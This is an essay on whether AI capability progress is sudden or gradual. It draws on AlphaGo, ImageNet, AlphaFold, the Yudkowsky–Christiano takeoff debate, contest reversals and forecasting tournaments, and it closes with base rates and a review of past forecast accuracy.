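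σ(α(θ − d))

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. If a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, the chance is 50%. A high α means that the question separates stronger models from weaker ones sharply. As long as enough models have taken both old and new tests, the formula can estimate how a model would have done on questions it never saw. On this measure, the best model's expected score across all the tests rose from 45% in May 2025 to 84% a year later.

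Some of the new tests also show differences that olympiads miss. In one, the group asks models to prove results from recent research papers that it has altered to make them false. A model does well if it identifies the error or reports that it has no proof. GPT-5.4, which got 95% on the USAMO, scored 38% on this test, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored under 5%.

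## Judging whether progress was a sudden jump or a steady climb

No public model scored above 30% on the 2025 US olympiad, and about a year later one scored 98%. Two exams can't show whether progress had sped up or had been steady for years, because they give no earlier rate to compare with. Longer records exist for chess, Go, image recognition and protein structures, and people have drawn opposite conclusions from them.

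### Two readings of the same record

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks AI can break trends and quickly pass through the range of human ability. His main example is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. It beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, Lee Sedol in March 2016, and the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned only from games against itself and reached a superhuman level after three days.

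Yudkowsky (2017) pointed out in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better without it. "Foom" is his word for a very sudden rise in AI ability. The economist Robin Hanson had disagreed with him, arguing that AI would advance gradually because each field needs its own accumulated knowledge and specialised parts from many companies. Go seemed to need neither. In two years, Go programs went from not coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any professional. Yudkowsky's case for a sudden rise had rested mostly on AI systems that redesign themselves, and he concluded from AlphaGo that even this was unnecessary. He admitted that he would have bet against such fast progress and lost money.

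In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo added little to existing AI technology but still broke the trend in Go. He said a program can share 95% of its design with an earlier one and get very different results. He also expected that after any breakthrough, somebody would find earlier systems that made it look gradual, and he didn't think finding them would prove much.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, thinks AI progress will probably be gradual. He argues that before anyone builds an extremely capable system, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that is nearly as useful. He thinks large jumps are rare, and rarer where a lot of money is at stake, because competing teams will already have made the easy improvements. Katja Grace of AI Impacts has collected much of the historical evidence for this view. Christiano still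 gives a sudden takeoff about one chance in three, according to Alexander (2022) in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

Scott Alexander offers a thought experiment that shows how the same progress can look both steady and sudden. An AI system's IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports a small improvement on some benchmark. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, the system transforms society. Its IQ grew by the same factor in both years, so the growth is a straight line on a logarithmic plot, even though someone watching only its effects would see nothing for years before the upheaval.

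Two people can agree on every score in a contest and still disagree about whether the change was sudden. But part of their dispute is factual, because a record of scores that goes back far enough can show whether the rate of improvement changed.

### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts measured jumps, which it calls discontinuities, by how many years early a result arrived. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives the example of a record that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new machine now reaches 800. The extra 200 units equal 100 years of progress at that rate, but only five years have passed, so the machine is 95 years ahead of schedule. AI Impacts called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a longer one large. It also called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new result to stand out.

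The researchers examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from ship sizes to superconductors. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate, and 15 had one equal to a century or more. Only ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust. One was the development of the first nuclear weapons, which made about 7,000 years of progress in energy per weight of explosive.

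The researchers describe those figures as a loose upper bound on how often technology jumps, because they looked for areas likely to contain jumps. This makes the results for AI more telling. Neither of the two AI trends they investigated, chess programs and image recognition, had a jump of even ten years.

AI Impacts' ten-year cut-off is too coarse for judging contests. Between 2006 and 2020, the top chess program's rating on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list rose from 2902 to 3558, or about 47 points a year. Four years of progress at that rate is about 190 points, enough to take a program from level with an opponent to winning 75% of the points. A jump too small for AI Impacts to count could therefore reverse a contest.

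The Swedish chess list contains one jump of that size, in 2008. That year the association moved some programs to a faster computer and also tested a new version of the leading program, Rybka. Two other rating lists kept their old hardware and jumped as well, so software must have contributed. The Swedish list's jump was larger than theirs by roughly 120 points, the same amount its average program gained. AI Impacts takes this as a sign that the new computer accounts for the difference. The list does not include Deep Blue, which ran on its own special hardware.

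Measuring jumps in years of progress at the previous rate also favours the gradual view in fast-moving fields. If a system's error rate halves every year, a ten-year jump requires cutting it about a thousandfold in one step, whereas a small gain can count as a century of progress in a field that has barely improved for decades.

### How long the human range took to cross

A second set of studies by AI Impacts estimates how long machines took to cross the human range.

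| Task | Beginner level | Top human level | Years | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 | The early rating has no clear source |
| Draughts | About 1956, or 1961 at the latest | 1994 | 33 to 38 | The program drew with the champion but never beat him |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | Over 30 | The early ratings are informed guesses |
| StarCraft | About 1998 | About 2019 | About 21 | The end point is high professional level |
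| ImageNet photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 | Few people have trained for the task |

Choosing the start and end dates involves some judgement. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) describes how Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, before Tinsley withdrew because of illness. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) chose 2017 as the end date because AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie. AlphaGo Zero would be expected to win more than half its games against Ke even if the earlier version would have won only 11%. For StarCraft, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) counts from the game's release, when its built-in opponent could already play at an untrained person's level.

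The exception, ImageNet, has a much less demanding human standard. Five people connected with the project tried the task with no time limit, and their median accuracy was 81%. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) sets the top of the range at a 5.1% error rate, achieved by the better of two researchers who had studied the categories. Nobody has practised ImageNet from childhood, as people do with chess, so a true world champion might make far fewer errors. In that case, the three years would cover only part of the human range. Image classifiers had also taken more than 14 years to reach beginner level.

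Human brains are very alike, so it needs explaining why AI sometimes takes a long time to get from the level of a human beginner to that of the best players or experts. Chess may use so little of what brains do well that a beginner plays almost as badly as anyone could. Another possible explanation is that machines have uneven abilities. A driverless car reacts faster than any person but may handle ice or a stray animal worse, so its overall performance can stay within the human range for years.

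The total time AI takes to cross the range of human skill in a game doesn't show how its speed varied along the way. Go programs took 25 years or more to get from beginner to strong amateur, which they reached by about 2012, and then passed every professional in the next five years. Computer Go can accurately be described as a 30-year crossing or a two-year upheaval, and the people who watched AlphaGo play Lee Sedol were seeing the upheaval.

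### How far AlphaGo was ahead of schedule

Christiano put a number on the Go jump during a written discussion in 2021 among Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky. (Ajeya Cotra is a researcher who forecasts AI progress.) He first estimated that the AlphaGo programs were about five years ahead of the earlier trend. He then redid the calculation in Elo points:

1. Go programs had been improving by about 200 points a year.
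2. The strongest AlphaGo version was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which is 16 years of progress at the old rate.
3. DeepMind got there in five years, so it was 11 years ahead.
4. More computing power during play explained at least two of those years, and ratings from games between versions of one program tend to exaggerate differences.

These corrections suggested seven to nine years. His best guess, "all things considered", was about ten, which he agreed was a lot more than five.

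Yudkowsky objected to the first version because Christiano had measured strength in stones, the extra pieces a weaker player gets as a handicap. He suspected that someone had searched for a scale on which AlphaGo looked predictable. Christiano replied that he used "stone" to mean a fixed number of Elo points, and that the graph of earlier progress dated from 2014, before AlphaGo existed. His reply is convincing, but so is Yudkowsky's general worry, since the estimate doubled within one conversation, mostly because Christiano changed units and rechecked the ratings.

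More hardware explains less of the jump than people thought at the time. In a 2017 survey of AI performance trends, Constantin noted that AlphaGo used far more hardware than earlier Go programs, and concluded that deep learning, AlphaGo's method of training neural networks with many layers, had not been shown to improve on the trend in Go. But the survey covered only the first published version of AlphaGo. AlphaGo Zero was far stronger and played on four of Google's specialised chips, compared with 48 for the version that beat Lee. AlphaGo Zero beat the May 2017 version 89–11, which implies a lead of about 360 Elo points. At the old rate, a gain of that size would have taken almost two years, but DeepMind published the result five months after the Ke match.

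One test would be whether Go ability also jumped inside DeepMind. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* raises the question of how many designs the company tried and how good the second-best one was. If DeepMind discarded many programs of intermediate strength, only the public saw a jump. DeepMind partly answered the question for AlphaGo Zero by publishing its rating during training. The rating rose continuously from random play, and after 36 hours it passed that of the version that beat Lee. Progress was smooth during training but extremely abrupt in calendar time. Outsiders still don't know how many earlier designs failed.

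By the end of the discussion, Christiano and Yudkowsky mostly agreed about Go but disagreed about what it implies for future AI progress. Christiano thinks the jump was possible because few people had worked on Go, so a wealthy company could find large improvements that a busier field would have found one at a time. He expects far fewer jumps like AlphaGo if investors put trillions of dollars into AI. Yudkowsky compares advanced AI to the first aeroplane and the atomic bomb, which had precursors but none that worked 80% as well.

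AlphaGo is good evidence that a new method can put progress on a neglected problem about ten years ahead of schedule. It is weaker evidence about programming and mathematics contests, where several rich companies have competed for years. Even the quality of AlphaGo's play was hard to judge at the time. Yudkowsky (2016) published *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* during the Lee match and added that AlphaGo's loss in game four had partly invalidated his thoughts.

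### ImageNet in 2012

ImageNet shows how much the size of a jump depends on the scale used to measure it. The best error rate in the competition was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet got 16.4%, or 15.3% for a variant trained with extra images.

The error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points in 2011 and by 9.4 in 2012, which is about four years of progress in one. By this measure, AlexNet arrived about three years early. But raw percentages are a poor measure of progress, because cutting the error rate from 50% to 49% is easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* repeats the calculation with the logarithm of the error rate and finds that AlexNet was four years early. Using one divided by the error rate, it finds six.

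All three estimates depend on a single earlier improvement, from 2010 to 2011. If the 2011 winner had been one percentage point better, the old rate would have been 3.4 points a year and AlexNet would have been only about a year and a half early on the raw scale.

Relative to the previous year, the error rate on ImageNet fell by about 9% in 2011, by 36% in 2012, and by an average of 40% a year from 2013 to 2015, when it reached 3.57%. "Jump" is a slightly misleading word for AlexNet's 2012 result, because it was the first of several yearly improvements of about that size.

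The same pattern appears elsewhere in the history of technology. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes progress in the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts. In 1986 researchers found a new family of superconductors. Its first member was only slightly above the old trend, so someone could have dismissed it as ordinary and missed the change that followed. The big jump came a year later, and the rate of progress rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year.

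A poor choice of scale can also hide progress. Constantin at first thought that progress in image recognition was slowing because accuracy was levelling off near 100%. Readers pointed out that it had to level off, since accuracy can't exceed 100%. When the error rate is plotted on a logarithmic scale, progress from 2010 to 2016 was roughly steady, apart from a jump in 2012.

### Protein structures in 2018 and 2020

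A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Every two years since 1994, teams in a contest called CASP have predicted the shapes of proteins from their amino acid sequences, before laboratories published the answers. The main score is the percentage of amino acids that a prediction places within a set distance of their true positions, averaged over four distances from 1 to 8 ångströms. An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre.

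| Year | Best median score on the hardest proteins | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | About 40 | A university team |
| 2018 | 58.9 | AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind |
| 2020 | 87.0 | AlphaFold 2 |

AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 across all the proteins in 2020. Scientists generally treat a score of about 90 as comparable to laboratory results.

The best score on the hardest proteins had changed little in the decade before 2018. If it had been rising by one point a year, which is probably generous, the 2018 result would be about 17 years ahead of schedule by AI Impacts' method. The 2020 result would be another 26 years ahead, measured from 2018 at the same rate. The organisers use new proteins each time, and an easier set could raise the median by several points, but hardly by the 28 points it rose between 2018 and 2020.

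The two gains have different explanations. In 2018 the next-best team scored 52.5, making about two thirds of the winner's gain over 2016 without DeepMind's resources. Most of that year's improvement came from across the field, which was adopting deep learning. In 2020 no other team came near AlphaFold 2. That gain is the clearest case in any contest described here of a single system breaking a trend. It is better evidence for Yudkowsky's reading than AlphaGo is, because CASP had drawn serious scientific competition for 26 years. Christiano could answer that the field was active but short of resources, since university groups had far less computing power than DeepMind.

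Yudkowsky notes that the second version of AlphaFold, unlike the first, was accurate enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's shape. That threshold in usefulness would have appeared even if the scores had risen evenly from 40 to 87.

### When the choice of metric makes the jump

Grace shows how gradual progress on one scale can cause a jump on another. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane could fly at about 30 mph, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner of 1909. If it had had the range to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in crossing speed. But planes could not cross non-stop until 1919, and by then they had become much faster, so the first non-stop flight was about four times as fast as the record liner. Speed and range had both improved step by step, but the record speed for crossing the Atlantic jumped by an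 amount that would have taken centuries at the old rate.

That jump was real for anyone who wanted to get to Europe quickly. It was also partly predictable, since anyone tracking the range of aeroplanes could have estimated when they would enter the contest. The desert races were similar, except that the quantity to track was distance between failures.

The curve a researcher fits to past data can matter as much as the scale. The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Measured against an exponential trend in ship size, the ship was about 400 years early. But warships had been growing along a steeper curve, which would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s, and against that curve it was only 11 to 13 years early.

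*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that steady improvement can look like a sudden jump because of how tests are scored. Other researchers had reported "emergent" abilities, which small language models lacked and larger ones suddenly showed, but many of the tests gave credit only for a perfect answer. A model that gets each symbol right 70% of the time gets a ten-symbol answer completely right about 3% of the time. At 90% per symbol it succeeds about 35% of the time, and at 97% it succeeds about 74% of the time.

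"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from how answers are scored. Models from the GPT-3 family appeared to learn arithmetic suddenly, but their improvement was smooth when the same answers were scored by how many symbols were wrong. When small models were given many more questions, their accuracy was low but above zero. In a large collection of language tests, more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gave partial credit. A harsh enough score also produced apparent jumps in image-recognition networks.

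Later work supports only part of the argument. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On some tests, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a certain value, then rose. This happened even with scores that gave partial credit, so the scoring method can't be the whole explanation. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that extra training on a task made the ability appear in weaker models. They could use the size of this shift to predict when the ability would emerge in models without the extra training. Some sudden gains are therefore real but partly predictable.

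A smoothly improving score is of limited use if nobody knows what the score means. Alexander describes an exchange about Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text for testing language models. Matthew Barnett, a forecaster, pointed out that OpenAI's GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend in performance on it. The writer Gwern answered that nobody can tell from a particular score that a model will be useful there and useless slightly below it. Yudkowsky agreed and called the reliance on such trends a shell game. Christiano replied that he was happy to predict gradual change in things people do care about, such as the money AI earns, and that critics who disliked his measure should propose their own.

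Christiano's demand is reasonable, because a claim that progress is sudden needs a measurable quantity as much as a claim that it is gradual. But contest organisers should not replace a strict score with a lenient one to get a smoother graph, since a program that is nearly correct may be worthless to the person who has to run it. The lenient score shows how fast ability is growing and the strict score shows when it becomes sufficient, so a good record includes both.

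### A bet on the olympiad and the pace of 2026

In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky found a prediction they disagreed on. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records that Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI system could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 under the contest's time limits, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Two companies' systems reached gold level in July 2025.

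Yudkowsky had given an AI gold about twice the chance that Christiano did, so the result should roughly double the odds in favour of his way of forecasting. It shouldn't raise them further, since he also thought gold was unlikely. The bet tested how fast AI would improve, not whether it would improve in jumps. The best AI score rose from 28 in 2024 to 35 in 2025, a difference of one solved problem, which a fast, steady climb would explain as well as a jump would.

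More recent data suggest a third possibility, that progress is continuous but speeding up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits several curves, including a straight line and one that steepens, to four measures of AI ability and checks how well each curve predicts results left out of the fit. Three of the four show strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

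Other measurements disagree about the most recent months. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) compares an index of AI ability from Anthropic with one from Epoch AI. Todd's best guess is that they differ because Anthropic's includes more programming and agent tasks, while difficult mathematics has more influence on Epoch AI's. If so, both indexes could be right, and whether progress jumped depends on the kind of work.

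### What would settle a particular case

For a single contest, five kinds of evidence can help to separate a steady climb from a jump.

| Evidence | Expected after a steady climb | Expected after a jump |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from several earlier editions | The new score is near the old trend on at least one reasonable scale | It is far above the trend on every reasonable scale |
| The old system on the new task | It comes fairly close to the new one | It does badly |
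| The developer's unpublished versions | Many, spread evenly between the two results | Few or none in between |
| Rival teams in the same year | Similar gains | One team far ahead |
| Later editions | The old rate continues | Progress returns to the old rate from a higher level |

If results in later editions of a contest keep improving faster than before, as they did on ImageNet, the rate of progress has changed. That matters more for a forecast than a single jump, because progress over the next few years should then follow the new trend.

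The second row needs care because an old system can do badly on a new task for reasons unrelated to general ability, such as a rule it never trained on. Extra computing power can also produce what looks like a jump in any row, so the comparison is cleaner if the developer gives both systems the same amount of it.

Most of this evidence is missing for the AtCoder reversal. The 2025 and 2026 heuristic scores have no common unit, and only two finals have included an OpenAI system. OpenAI could fill much of the gap by running its 2025 model on the 2026 mirror problem for two days. A score near that of the human finalists would suggest that most of the winning margin came from recent progress. Testing saved versions from the months between could show whether that progress came in one step or many.

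## Counting the contests that did not turn around

Most of the contests described so far are famous because a machine lost and then won soon afterwards. Contests that machines keep losing get much less attention. Because of this selection effect, a collection of well-known cases makes fast reversals look more common than they are.

Selective reporting can greatly exaggerate how often machines reverse a defeat. Suppose machines lose 100 contests one year, then win 15 of them and lose the other 85 again the next. If journalists write about 80% of the reversals but only 5% of the repeated losses, readers will hear of 12 reversals and about four repeated losses. They might conclude that machines reverse three-quarters of their defeats, when the true figure is 15%.

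### Years from defeat to win

The best correction is to list contests regardless of how they turned out. No complete list exists, but the table below adds some slow and unfinished cases to the reversals covered earlier. It gives two counts because the dates are often debatable. The shorter count generally starts when the winning program or a close predecessor lost, and it ends with any reasonable win. The longer count starts with the first serious public defeat of any program and ends with a win that a strict judge would accept.

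| Contest | Shorter count, in years | Longer count, in years |
|---|---|---|
| Gran Turismo | 0.3 (July to October 2021) | 0.3 |
| Dota 2 | 0.7 (2018–2019) | 0.7 |
| StarCraft II | 0.8 (2019, on the public ladder) | Disputed since 2019 |
| AtCoder heuristic final | 1 (2025–2026) | 1 |
| Mathematics olympiad, gold level | 1 (2024–2025) | 1 |
| Informatics olympiad | 1 (2024 to gold level in 2025) | 2 (to beating the best student in 2026) |
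| Half-marathon, robots against people | 1 (2025–2026) | 1 |
| Limit poker | 1 (2007–2008) | 31 (1984–2015) |
| Chess, against the world champion | 1.2 (1996–1997) | 8 (1989–1997) |
| Desert race | 1.6 (2004–2005) | 1.6 |
| No-limit poker | 1.7 (2015–2017) | 33 (1984–2017) |
| Draughts | 2 (1992–1994) | 29 (1966–1995) |
| Forecasting | 2 (2024–2026, in an open cup) | Unwon against professionals |
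| Drone racing | 2.5 (2019–2022) | 5 (2019–2025) |
| Debate | 7 (2019–2026, on a different test) | No formal rematch |
| Crosswords | 9 (2012–2021) | 9 |
| Football, robots against people | Unwon | Unwon |

Machines turned around 13 of the 17 contests within about two years on the shorter count, but only seven contests on the longer count. AlphaGo is not included because it never lost a match to a person.

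### The slow cases

In 1989 Garry Kasparov beat Deep Thought, a chess computer from Carnegie Mellon University, 2–0 in a single day. Its main builders moved to IBM and developed Deep Blue, which won a match against him in 1997, eight years after Deep Thought's loss. Accounts that start with Kasparov's first match against Deep Blue, in 1996, leave out most of this work.

Draughts took even longer. In 1966 an IBM program by Arthur Samuel lost all eight of its games against two players competing for the world championship. In 1992 the Canadian program Chinook lost to the champion, Marion Tinsley, by four wins to two, with 33 draws. It won the man-machine title when Tinsley fell ill during their 1994 match, and defended it against Don Lafferty in 1995. Tinsley, the best player in the game's history, died that year, so Chinook never won a match against him.

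Poker looks fast only if the count starts with the university programs. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* starts with ORAC, which Michael Caro wrote in the early 1980s. ORAC reportedly beat professionals in private tests in 1983, then lost most of its games against champions at the 1984 World Series of Poker. Nobody kept official records, so its strength is unclear. The University of Alberta's Polaris won its rematch in 2008, but the margin could have been luck. The strict end point for limit poker is therefore 2015, when Alberta's Cepheus played the two-player game so close to perfectly that no opponent could expect to beat it.

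Dr.Fill, a crossword program by Matthew Ginsberg, is a particularly useful case because it entered the same event repeatedly. It came 141st among about 600 people at the American Crossword Puzzle Tournament in 2012 and 11th in 2017. It came first in 2021, by 15 points out of more than 12,800, after Ginsberg combined it with a neural network from the University of California, Berkeley. If someone had asked after each tournament whether Dr.Fill would win the next one, the correct answer would have been "no" seven times before it was "yes".

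At a 2019 drone race in Texas, a professional pilot flew the course in about half the time of the best autonomous drone. Three years later, the University of Zurich's autonomous drone, Swift, beat three champion pilots on a track in the university's own test hall, winning 15 of 25 races. If the drone and the pilots were equally good, the drone would win at least 15 of 25 races about one time in five. In 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat leading human pilots at a public event in Abu Dhabi.

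IBM's Project Debater argued for preschool subsidies against the debating champion Harish Natarajan in 2019. Audience support for subsidies fell from 79% to 62% and opposition rose from 13% to 30%, so Natarajan won. IBM never staged a rematch. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI persuaded people better than debate champions did and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This is strong evidence that machines have passed people in persuasion, but it is not a reversal of the 2019 result, because the systems, the task and the judging were different.

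### Robot football against people

RoboCup, a yearly robotics competition founded in 1997, aims to field a team of humanoid robots that can beat the human World Cup winners by 2050. Alessandra Rossi, one of its trustees, played on a human team against the winning humanoid team of 2025. She says in Robohub's *Taking humanoid soccer to the next level* (2026) that the humans won, although the robots were surprisingly fast. The robots had only recently begun to play three a side instead of two, and to play without a person walking behind each one in case it fell.

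On 5 July 2026, two full teams of eleven humanoid robots played each other for the first time, and B-Human of Bremen beat HTWK Robots of Leipzig 4–0, according to RoboCup's *While the World Watches Soccer, Robots Made History in Incheon* (2026). The result does not show how robots would fare against people. Experts cited in Global Times' *Chinese team defends RoboCup 2026 title as embodied AI in sports draws* (2026) think the robots still lag far behind human players, although progress has accelerated dramatically.

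Robots are closer to matching people in single skills than in whole games. In *Move over, Messi! Robot footballers thrill crowds in South Korea*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, a B-Human spokesman said one company had demonstrated a robot that kicks as hard as a person. He expects robots to beat people by 2050. They could lose more than twenty more times before then without proving him wrong, and each loss would probably get less coverage than the first win.

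### Forecasting against professionals

Forecasting is the best-documented contest whose outcome is still in dispute. The website Metaculus has run five tournaments in which a team of its best-performing AI systems, or bots, answered the same questions as a team of professional forecasters. The questions concern events such as elections, company results and petrol prices. To score a yes-or-no question, Metaculus divides the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave it, then multiplies the natural logarithm of that ratio by 100. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse.

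| Season | Bots' average score against the professionals | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January–April 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

A score of −20 means that when the professionals gave a 60% chance to an outcome that occurred, the bots typically gave it about 49%. At −1.25, the bots would give it 59%. The change between the last two tournaments is almost four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be luck. But in the individual rankings in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, nine of the ten professionals finished above every bot.

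The conditions somewhat favored the professionals, who had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments, while the bots had an hour and a half.

Bots have done better in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to anyone. In spring 2026, people took the top two places and a bot came third. In the summer edition, which ended on 5 September, bots came first, second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* notes that the entrants are not necessarily the world's best. A forecaster who works with Preseen, the company whose bot came third in spring, concedes that the recent tournament successes are closer to exhibition results than strict head-to-head contests. His comment appeared in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), which was written before the summer cup ended.

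The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI with superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events. By July 2026 the best systems were statistically level with them, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. But the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time.

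Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disagrees that AI has caught up. Its *Not So Fast* reports that before the US Federal Reserve's September 2025 meeting, its forecasters put the chance of an interest-rate cut at 100%, while an AI system's estimate fluctuated below 90% before moving closer to 100%. The company has a commercial stake in this claim, and a single meeting proves little, but it says its forecasters have consistently beaten the market on such decisions, while the AI system only matched it.

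On this evidence, bots have beaten good amateurs and are about level with professionals. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) says they equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. But on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, experts told the blog that AI was still behind the best superforecasters.

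### A rough base rate

The base rate for "loses this year, wins next year" is how often that happens across similar contests. We can estimate it by treating the table like the distances in the desert races. Each contest adds its years of waiting to a total, and each win counts once. A contest that hasn't been won adds its years up to December 2026 but no win. If there are w wins in T total years of waiting, the chance of a win within the next year is 1 − exp(−w/T).

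| Cases included | Wins | Years of waiting | Chance of a win within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 17, shorter count | 16 | 36 | 36% |
| All 17, longer count | 13 | 142 | 9% |
| Longer count, without the seven fast reversals | 6 | 134 | 4% |
| Longer count, first defeat in 2015 or later | 7 | 31 | 20% |
| Longer count, first defeat in 2020 or later | 5 | 9 | 42% |

The estimates range from 4% to 42%, almost entirely because they include different cases. The 4% is too low because it leaves out seven contests precisely because machines won them quickly. The 42% is probably too high because five of its seven contests are in the table only because they turned around. It also rests on so few contests that a single dating choice can change it. Dating football from RoboCup's founding in 1997, instead of from the 2025 match, would remove football from that row and push the figure even higher.

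For a contest that AI companies enter today, a chance of roughly 20% to 40% is a reasonable starting point. The formula assumes the chance is the same every year, which is wrong for a program like Dr.Fill that climbs from 141st place. Dr.Fill's chance was close to zero after its first tournament and much higher by the last few, so a forecaster has to adjust the base rate for how close the machine already is to winning.

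### What happens after the machine wins

The table includes only comebacks by machines. There is little data on comebacks by people, because developers tend to stop competing once their system has won. IBM declined Kasparov's request for another match and retired Deep Blue. DeepMind withdrew AlphaGo from competition after it beat Ke Jie, and OpenAI did the same with its Dota 2 system soon after the match against OG. Nobody knows whether Kasparov would have won a third match in 1998, but he might well have, given how close the second one was.

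People sometimes beat machines again when they get the chance. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine beat a leading Go program in 14 of 15 games by exploiting a weakness that other software had found. Such games rarely take place at a championship, so a list of championship results makes it look as if people never won again after the machine's first win.

The Metaculus Cup is a better test because it continues no matter who wins, but its results vary a lot from season to season. Only four of the top ten entrants from spring 2026, two people and two bots, were also in the top ten partway through the summer cup, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. A person could easily win a later edition, which would be only weak evidence that bots had got worse.

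### How past forecasts did

Others besides Christiano and Yudkowsky forecast whether AI would reach gold level at the mathematics olympiad by 2025, which it did that July.

| Forecaster | When | Chance given |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in a forecasting tournament | 2022 | 2.3% |
| Paul Christiano | 2021 | Under 8% |
| Experts in the same tournament | 2022 | 8.6% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 2021 | At least 16% |

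Every forecast in the table was below 50%, but Yudkowsky gave the outcome about seven times the probability that the superforecasters did. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* also records a separate forecast by Christiano, that AI had less than a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem at any olympiad from 2022 to 2025. The 2025 result favored his forecast, since both gold-level systems failed on problem 6. He had thought gold was more likely than solving the hardest problem because four solved problems are sometimes enough for gold, and AI would have four years to get a set of problems that suited it.

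Christiano's 8% is about 2% per contest when spread over those four olympiads, and Yudkowsky's 16% is about 4%. Such low figures were easier to defend in 2021 than in the summer of 2024, when relying on them meant ignoring that Google's system had just finished one point short of gold.

The tournament brought together 169 experts and superforecasters, who also predicted scores on three AI benchmarks. Across the benchmarks and the olympiad, superforecasters gave what happened an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave it 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. The same people expected too much progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so general caution about technology doesn't explain their low probabilities for AI. Across all 38 questions with known answers, though,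 the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple formula that extended the current trend.

More recent forecasts were also often too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions, including his own, against 18 months of progress. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. More than a thousand AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI agents, to one of those problems.

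Todd gives two reasons for his misses. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he forecast a pace between the old trend and the new one instead of following the new one. He also underestimated how quickly low scores can grow. If a score doubles at regular intervals, it takes as long to go from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%, though the second gain is five times as large in percentage points.

Todd's scoring also has a selection effect, since he chose which forecasts to discuss. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looked at a different set and found that the median forecasts were mostly close. For FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The exception was a cybersecurity benchmark, on which forecasters were 20 percentage points too low. Todd also reports that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic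 output so far. The record therefore supports raising forecasts of AI test scores more than raising every forecast about AI.

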